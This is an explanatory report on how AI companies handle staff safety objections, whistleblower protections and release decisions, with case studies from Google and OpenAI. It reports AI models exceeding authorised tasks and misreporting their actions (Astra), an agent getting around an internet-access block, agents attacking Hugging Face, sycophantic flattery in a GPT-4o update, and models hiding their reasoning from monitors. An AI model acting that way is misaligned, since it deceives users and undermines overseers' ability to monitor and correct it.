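Direct evidence from AI is scarce. Raji and colleagues tried out their audit on hypothetical products, so they could not show that it made a real product safer.

*Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports a small experiment in which 23 participants thought aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is decent evidence that a document can direct attention, but the participants were not working under a manager or toward a launch date.

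Surgical checklists are a related practice that has been tested in larger studies. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists, although the hospitals reported high compliance. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and trained their teams, while many in Ontario may simply have filled in the form. Raji and colleagues share this concern and advise against yes-or-no questions, because describing a check that nobody carried out is harder than ticking a box.

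This suggests that a record changes conduct mainly when someone will read it and ask questions. OpenAI has begun to bring in outside readers, including METR, and the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. A company could also check its own records with fairly little effort, by counting how many of its last 20 releases changed after a written objection and how many of the other objections ever received a reply.

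## Channels for raising concerns and protection from retaliation

An objection gets into a decision record only if someone agrees to write it down. An employee whose manager refuses, or whose complaint is about that manager, needs someone else to tell and some assurance that she won't lose her job for it. AI companies have policies for this, and since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has set minimum requirements for the largest developers.

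### A report two weeks before launch

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI learns on 1 March that a team skipped a required cybersecurity test on a model due out on 15 March. Her manager tells her to drop it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a suspected breach under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, but several details of what happens next come from SB 53:

1. Receipt. She can go to another manager, or use the hotline that OpenAI's board announced in March 2024 for employees and contractors.

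2. Anonymity. The hotline accepts anonymous reports, and SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous route. If only four people knew about the skipped test, though, her manager could probably guess who reported it.

3. Investigation. OpenAI has promised to investigate such reports and correct any breach it confirms, but its framework names no investigator and sets no deadline.

4. Reply. SB 53 entitles her to a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response.

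5. The board. The company must share such reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

Nothing in this sequence delays the launch. The directors might not hear until the end of March, when customers would already have been using the model for two weeks, and her first update might not arrive until 1 April. The investigator may act sooner, but a channel with monthly and quarterly deadlines is better suited to establishing afterwards that a team broke the rules than to getting the test run in time.

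### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff make such reports anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to one or more board members instead. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but SB 53 now requires an anonymous reporting channel and regular reports to directors, regardless of a company's own policy.

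Google DeepMind appears to have no separate published channel for reporting breaches of its Frontier Safety Framework. Under Google's general code of conduct, employees should take concerns to a manager, human resources or the company's ethics and compliance office, which also runs a helpline that accepts anonymous reports. The code prohibits retaliation. But it covers many kinds of misconduct, from bribery to harassment, and whoever answers the helpline may not know what a dangerous-capability test is or be able to judge whether a team ran it properly.

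All three companies offer anonymity and promise not to retaliate. They differ more in who hears the concern first, and Anthropic's arrangement was the clearest on what happens when the complaint is about that person.

Stelling and colleagues included "speak-up culture" among the 65 criteria in their December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks. Broadly, a framework earned credit for giving staff a way to report problems and for protecting those who used it. Scores across all 65 criteria ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could gain marks for a hotline that none of its employees trusted, or lose marks because it described a good channel only in its staff handbook and not in its framework.

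### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also undermine its own reporting policy through its contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning it, so current employees had little chance of learning what they would face when they left.

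Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it.

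Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained them, and said that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic later wrote a similar promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked companies to drop clauses that barred criticism of the company over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to protect employees who went public after other routes had failed. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported lawbreaking, but many of the risks the signatories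 feared were not illegal.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 deals with part of that gap. An employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law, as long as the danger arises from a catastrophic risk. The Act's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which is much the same as the threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. An employee can also report a breach of the Act. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so skipping a test may count as a breach.

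The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. A developer may not punish an employee for such a report, or use a contract to prevent one. If it does, the employee can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

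This is a demanding standard for the company, but SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester probably qualifies, but a billing engineer who happens to see an alarming result may not. Older California law does protect most employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation. Someone worried about a chatbot's effect on lonely users would probably be no better protected under SB 53 than under OpenAI's own rules.

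SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out reporters and outside researchers, so the law does not protect an employee who sends evidence to a newspaper or to a nonprofit that tests models for the company.

### European and British law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback to the person who made it within three months. Workers may also go straight to a public authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

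The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, a court presumes retaliation until the employer proves otherwise. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, so an employee who thinks a lawful release is reckless has a weaker claim than under SB 53. An engineer in San Francisco might be able to use the AI Office's reporting tool but have no recourse in a European court if her American employer dismissed her.

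Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where a 1998 law protects workers who disclose a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal or catastrophic. Workers qualify for protection most easily when they disclose to their employer or a designated regulator, and must meet much stricter conditions if they go to the press.

### The stalled federal bill

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would create one, was introduced in May 2025 and sent to committee. In late September 2026 its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

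The bill, S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, among others. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

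The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, also contained whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor as of September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to use their majority but without a settled plan for AI, so the bill's chances next year are hard to judge.

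### Whether a busy hotline is a bad sign

Laws and policies can create a channel, but employees still have to use it. Executives may see a rise in reports as a sign that their company is getting worse. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested that idea in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other businesses, gave them records of more than a million reports from employees of publicly traded US companies. They compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the fines and lawsuits the company later faced.

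Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid out less. In an early version of the study, companies that used the reporting system one standard deviation more had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less to settle them.

One explanation is that managers learn about problems early enough to fix them. Another is that a well-run company has fewer problems to begin with, and its employees trust it enough to report the ones they see. In that case, the numbers would look much the same even if the hotline were useless.

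Suppose company A has 100 problems in a year and its staff report 20% of them. Company B has 50 problems, and its staff report 60%. Neither company ever acts on a report, and one problem in ten ends in a lawsuit.

| | Problems | Reports | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Company B | 50 | 30 | 5 |

Company B has 50% more reports than Company A and half as many lawsuits, although nobody at either company read the reports. Stubben and Welch could adjust for factors such as company size, but trust in management is much harder to measure. To isolate the hotline's effect, researchers would need something like a group of companies that introduced hotlines at randomly chosen times.

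Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, since a model can do serious damage without anyone suing. Still, the study is decent evidence against treating a lack of internal reports as a good sign. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lists employees actively using internal channels, and the company acting on what they report, among the signs of a healthy approach to risk. By that standard, a fall in reports after a company dismisses well-known safety researchers should worry its board.

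### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three such researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had tested whether models behaved as intended and had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

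Korbak and Balesni were particularly concerned about monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the working notes it writes before it answers. Investigators had used those notes to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, some AI developers were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for how companies could avoid this. Balesni shared a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

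By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the attack. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. Korbak had also complained within OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

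On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

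On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking the story and wrote that it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They believed they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing the policies for it while Korbak worked on it. They warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

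OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They did not publish the findings. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three researchers for their willingness to speak up.

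### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed all three, that Korbak's job involved working with METR, and that the researchers had raised safety concerns inside the company. Neither disputes that Korbak and Greenblatt used Signal, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. OpenAI even agrees with the letter that preserving monitorability will take an industry-wide commitment. The disagreement is about the following points:

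| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They broke policy more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator |
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation | The policies were clear |
| Did it matter that they used Signal? | Disappearing messages are a basic security precaution | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
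| What did Wang do wrong? | She had asked to lose access to the inbox, opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | The stated reasons were a pretext | The decision had nothing to do with raising concerns |

The two sides also differ on how much OpenAI explained. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed the executive's email. If OpenAI did not object to the access, it has yet to explain publicly what she did wrong.

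KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told the public radio network NPR about the repeated violations. OpenAI did not specify them, so outsiders can't test the claim. The researchers' account is much more detailed, so OpenAI could contradict it if it were false, but the researchers may not know everything the investigators found. They also have an interest in how people see their dismissal. The deleted messages might have proved a leak or cleared the people OpenAI accused.

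Both accounts could also be partly right. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in employees it found less troublesome. The best evidence would be the written policy in force in August and how OpenAI treated other employees who messaged outsiders on Signal. If those employees kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

SB 53 might protect the three in court for their warnings to managers, if they reasonably believed that the loss of monitorability posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would probably not be protected, because the Act does not cover disclosures to either. The federal bill, as LegisLetter describes it, would not obviously change that.

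### After the letter

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Later in October, OpenAI announced it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. So it had not cut METR off, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. METR has since hired Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything to The Information.

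On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked for a promise that it would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. The three researchers do not appear to have sued by early December.

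The case resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted at the time that the dismissals were reportedly over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing anything he thought sensitive, and that OpenAI disagreed about one detail. Balesni also says he removed the sensitive parts before sharing his proposal. Outsiders haven't seen enough to judge either case, but an employee who has to decide alone what counts as sensitive is taking a considerable risk.

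### How unclear rules silence people

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate and it dismissed the three for serious breaches unrelated to their opinions, their colleagues still don't know what those breaches were. They know that three people who criticised the company's direction, two of whom worked closely with METR, were suddenly gone, so someone about to call METR can't tell whether it is safe to do so.

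Even a small risk of retaliation adds up. If an employee thinks there is a 2% chance she will lose her job each time she talks to an outside evaluator, and she has 50 such conversations in a year, her chance of losing it that year is 64%. She will probably take only the calls she can't avoid, and the evaluator will get shorter answers even if no manager has threatened anyone.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid both to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he has a stake in the dispute, and no one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's leaders say that critical debates about safety happen there every day. Both could be true if people still argue freely in meetings but no longer want to email their concerns to METR.

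OpenAI has respectable reasons for not explaining more. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private to protect the people involved, and anything the company published could be used in a lawsuit. But it could explain the rule without discussing the individuals, for example by publishing an anonymised list of the kinds of conduct that lead to dismissal, or by telling staff which messaging apps they may use with outside evaluators. The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister that January, after she had objected to a product, also left it unclear which conduct could lead to dismissal.

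### Why companies still need secrets

No AI company could let every employee decide which secrets to share. A leaked description of a model's design could save a rival months of work. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, would let someone run the model without its developer's safeguards. Test results can contain instructions for an attack or private conversations with users.

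Secrecy can help safety. Pachocki worried that the report about Astra might start a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and the dismissed researchers thought the report undermined their attempt to prevent such a race. More openness about the risk might have helped them, but publishing details of the technique probably would not have.

Companies can be specific about what staff may share. Under a deal in October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories. One exception was model architectures, which Anthropic considered especially likely to leak. Under that rule, an employee knows she can discuss a failed test but not the design of the next model. A company could also name someone to answer borderline questions within a day, and promise not to punish anyone who follows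 the answer.

That still leaves the problem Korbak and Balesni were worried about, in which the architecture itself is the danger. Under the rule, an Anthropic employee who thought a new design would make a model impossible to monitor could not describe the design to METR. She would need a director or government official who was allowed to hear the details and knew enough to understand them.

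## Whether objections from staff have changed AI releases

An objection changed a decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. An employee can raise a concern through the right channel and keep her job, and the company may still release the model. Even a delay doesn't prove that anyone listened to her, because companies postpone launches for many reasons.

Suppose a tester objects to a launch on Monday and the company postpones it on Wednesday. The objection made no difference if managers had learned on Sunday that they lacked the servers to run the model, because they would have postponed the launch anyway. An objection can also change a launch without stopping it, for example by leading the company to release the model on the planned day to 10,000 users instead of 10 million.

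Nobody can observe what the company would have done if the tester had not objected, so outsiders have to infer the objection's effect from indirect evidence. It helps to know whether the plan changed soon after the objection and before other pressures arose, what the decision-makers wrote at the time, and what the company did with similar products that nobody opposed.

The test gives a strange result when two objections would each have been enough. If staff and investors both want to cancel a product, and either group could have forced the cancellation alone, the product would still be cancelled without one of them, so by this test neither group changed anything. In such cases it is better to ask whether the staff would have succeeded without the investors.

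### Objections, test results and procedures

An objection is a staff member's argument that the company should decide differently. It differs from a failed test, which is a measurement that a rule may already require the company to act on. Press reports tend to treat the two as the same thing because the same people often run the tests and raise the objections.

A company may also release a product over staff objections and then change its procedure for the next release. The new procedure can matter more in the long run than a change to one release, because it applies to every later launch, but it comes too late for people who used the original product.

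### Bard

Google's staff objected to Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, both informally and through an official review. In February 2023 an employee called the chatbot "worse than useless" in a message to an internal group and asked the company not to launch it. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that nearly 7,000 people viewed the message and many of them agreed. One employee who tried Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly cause a crash.

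In March, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group officially objected to the launch of Bard, submitting a risk evaluation that recommended blocking it. According to two people familiar with the process, the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Their account appears in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

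Gennai told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She told Bloomberg and Business Insider (*Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023) that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards.

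Her reply does not contradict the claim that she removed the recommendation, since she thought the reviewers should not have made one. The dispute is over whether she also softened the description of the risks, and anyone with both versions of the document could settle it. If the senior leaders saw only the second version, they may not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch, much as the officials who launched Challenger did not know that engineers still objected.

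Google also said it had launched Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates, which would mean that the objectors lost the main argument but won a concession. The timing makes it doubtful that the two reviewers' objections had this effect. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and had decided that the public might forgive the faults of products called "experiments". If so, Google had chosen the label about three months before the reviewers wrote anything. Earlier objections may have influenced the choice, because Google's staff had disagreed about generative AI for years. But a company might also limit a new product to some users to see whether it works.

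The reviewers were probably arguing against a decision Google had already made. Gennai told her staff that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told the executives on a powerful review council that releasing AI was the company's priority and asked for their concerns, adding "Let's get in line". In December she had advised her group that a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch, although child safety would still require 100%.

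Microsoft did much the same with its Bing chatbot. Ethicists and other employees warned in several documents in 2022 that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, and the company released the chatbot in February 2023. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible-AI officer, replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that the company had linked the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate. The link to search results changed the product, but her reply does not show that the warnings led to it.

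### GPT-4o and o1

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's safety teams asked for more time to test GPT-4o. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. Murati, then chief technology officer, told them the launch date could not change. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference. Anonymous sources said OpenAI had chosen the date to draw attention away from Google.

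Other employees gave the Washington Post a similar account. The Decoder's summary of the Post's report, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, puts the testing period at one week. OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party before testing began, according to the version of the report that the Sun Journal carried.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, Ayag reported for the news site Rappler. The company had also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine release dates.

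OpenAI did not give its safety teams the delay they wanted before launching GPT-4o. Before they finished testing, the teams had made a preliminary assessment that OpenAI could safely launch the model. The case is therefore evidence that the company would not move a launch date for its testers, which is less serious than launching a model they had judged unsafe.

After the launch, a researcher reportedly found that GPT-4o might present a "high" risk of persuading people to change their views. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium" and had said it would not release a model rated "high". The company blamed the later result on a flaw in the method. If the researcher was right, a few more days might have given the staff who asked for more time a failed test, which OpenAI's own rule would have required it to act on. The people who decide how long testing lasts therefore have some control over what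 it can find.

The same report describes a dispute over o1, a step-by-step reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Some employees thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough. One anonymous source said that many teams under Murati were convinced it wasn't ready, that OpenAI overruled them, and that Altman wanted to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously and released it safely.

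At first OpenAI offered only a less capable preview of o1 and a smaller version. This may have been a concession to staff who had objected, but no one has reported that it was, and companies often release previews for commercial reasons.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has published its own account of a warning it overruled, which makes this case better documented than most. In April 2025 the company was choosing between several new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. It ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing their reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

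HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going, and it agreed with users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear). OpenAI launched HH anyway because of its performance figures.

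OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) agrees that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. If so, managers overruled a hunch, which is easier to excuse than overruling the specific warning that the Times's sources describe. OpenAI says it considered withholding the update on the testers' word alone, decided to launch, and made "the wrong call".

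OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It began restoring an older version on Monday, which took about a day. The testers had been right, but OpenAI would almost certainly have withdrawn the update because of the complaints even if no tester had raised concerns. The withdrawal also did not fully solve the problem. Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the restored version.

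OpenAI then changed its launch procedure. It promised to treat deception, unreliability, hallucination (making things up) and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release reviews. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

Model Behavior's objection did not change the release, but it probably helped to change OpenAI's procedure. After so much public embarrassment, OpenAI would surely have added a sycophancy test without it. The objection probably had more influence on the company's promise to give testers' judgement more weight, because that promise was a response to having ignored their warning.

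### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further protections. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported the exchange in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* for the New York Times, which had seen messages.

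Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that the company needed to move faster and said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in testing, according to the full article, which DT Next reprinted. The article notes that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. It does not name the executives who answered the emails.

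The employees asked for better monitoring during tests, not for OpenAI to cancel a release. But they were told the request was refused because of the release schedule, and they say their warnings changed nothing.

A later incident suggests that better monitoring might have shortened the July attack without preventing it. On 20 September, according to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training got around a block on internet access, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. The employees' request was reasonable whether or not better monitoring would have prevented the attack, because they could not have known what the models would do.

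### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the plan and raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026. The company cited alleged sex discrimination, which she denies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

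She was dismissed soon after she objected, which could have been retaliation or the result of an unrelated complaint that happened to arrive at the same time. An outsider would need to know when a colleague first complained about her, who investigated, and whether the people who dismissed her had argued with her about adult mode. None of this is public, and the reasons for OpenAI's October dismissals are also disputed.

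Beiermeister's objection did not stop adult mode, which continued for more than two months after she left. In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. By then the company had delayed it twice and faced opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that a spokesperson confirmed the project was "on hold".

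OpenAI employees worried that "Adult Mode" would make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and expose children to sexual material. The company's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned that it could become a "sexy suicide coach". The software that estimated users' ages mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. If that rate applied to all of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users, about 12 million children could have been treated as adults.

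OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve adult mode. Investors reportedly saw too little benefit for the risk, and Android Authority notes that the company had delayed the feature earlier that month to work on higher priorities. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video app, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that the company wanted to concentrate on its core projects, and that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive.

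Staff had objected since at least the start of January without stopping the project, so their objections alone were probably not enough. By March, investors had also begun complaining and the company was cutting other products. But the staff's objections may have helped delay the launch until then. If adult mode had come out during the winter, investors would have been objecting to a feature that people were already paying for, and OpenAI might have kept it. This is speculation, and the delays may have had more to do with the age check. If it is right, though, the staff's objections mattered even though the investors made the final difference.

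As of 6 September 2026, ChatGPT's adult content option had no launch date and the usual restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

The age check may still be a problem. In October, Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, published tests in which researchers sent ChatGPT 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults, with strong hints that the user was a teenager. Some prompts gave the user's age as 13. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that the chatbot acknowledged these ages but did not switch the accounts to its teen settings. OpenAI disputed the findings and said most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were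 fully active, according to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). That might explain why parents received so few alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain why the chatbot didn't act on a stated age.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and had sometimes misreported its actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that persists with a hard task may be more likely to exceed its authority.

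The New York Times reported that OpenAI held the model back over security concerns raised by its researchers. Those concerns may have been the test results themselves. No published account describes a manager who wanted to launch anyway or a researcher who had to persuade one. If the safety team reported a failure and leadership agreed, the review worked as intended and the decision was not a response to dissent.

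OpenAI also had ways to measure these faults. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, lists sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The testers who doubted the April 2025 update had no such measurement of sycophancy, and a favourable A/B test outweighed their doubts. After that episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, so those testers may have had a small part in a decision 17 months later, although by then the company had many other reasons to test for deception.

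Publicity was one of those reasons. OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and on 25 September it disclosed the training incident from five days earlier and paused much of its work on its most capable models. A month before, when OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, Dan Shipper, the head of the media and software company Every, described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Launching a model that exceeded its authority would have been embarrassing that autumn even if every researcher had approved. The decision still had a downside, because OpenAI gave up the launch the day before a developer conference where it would normally present new products.

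OpenAI later released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. OpenAI said Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). If this claim is accurate, OpenAI held back the model that did badly on these points and released the one that did well, which suggests it was acting on the measurements.

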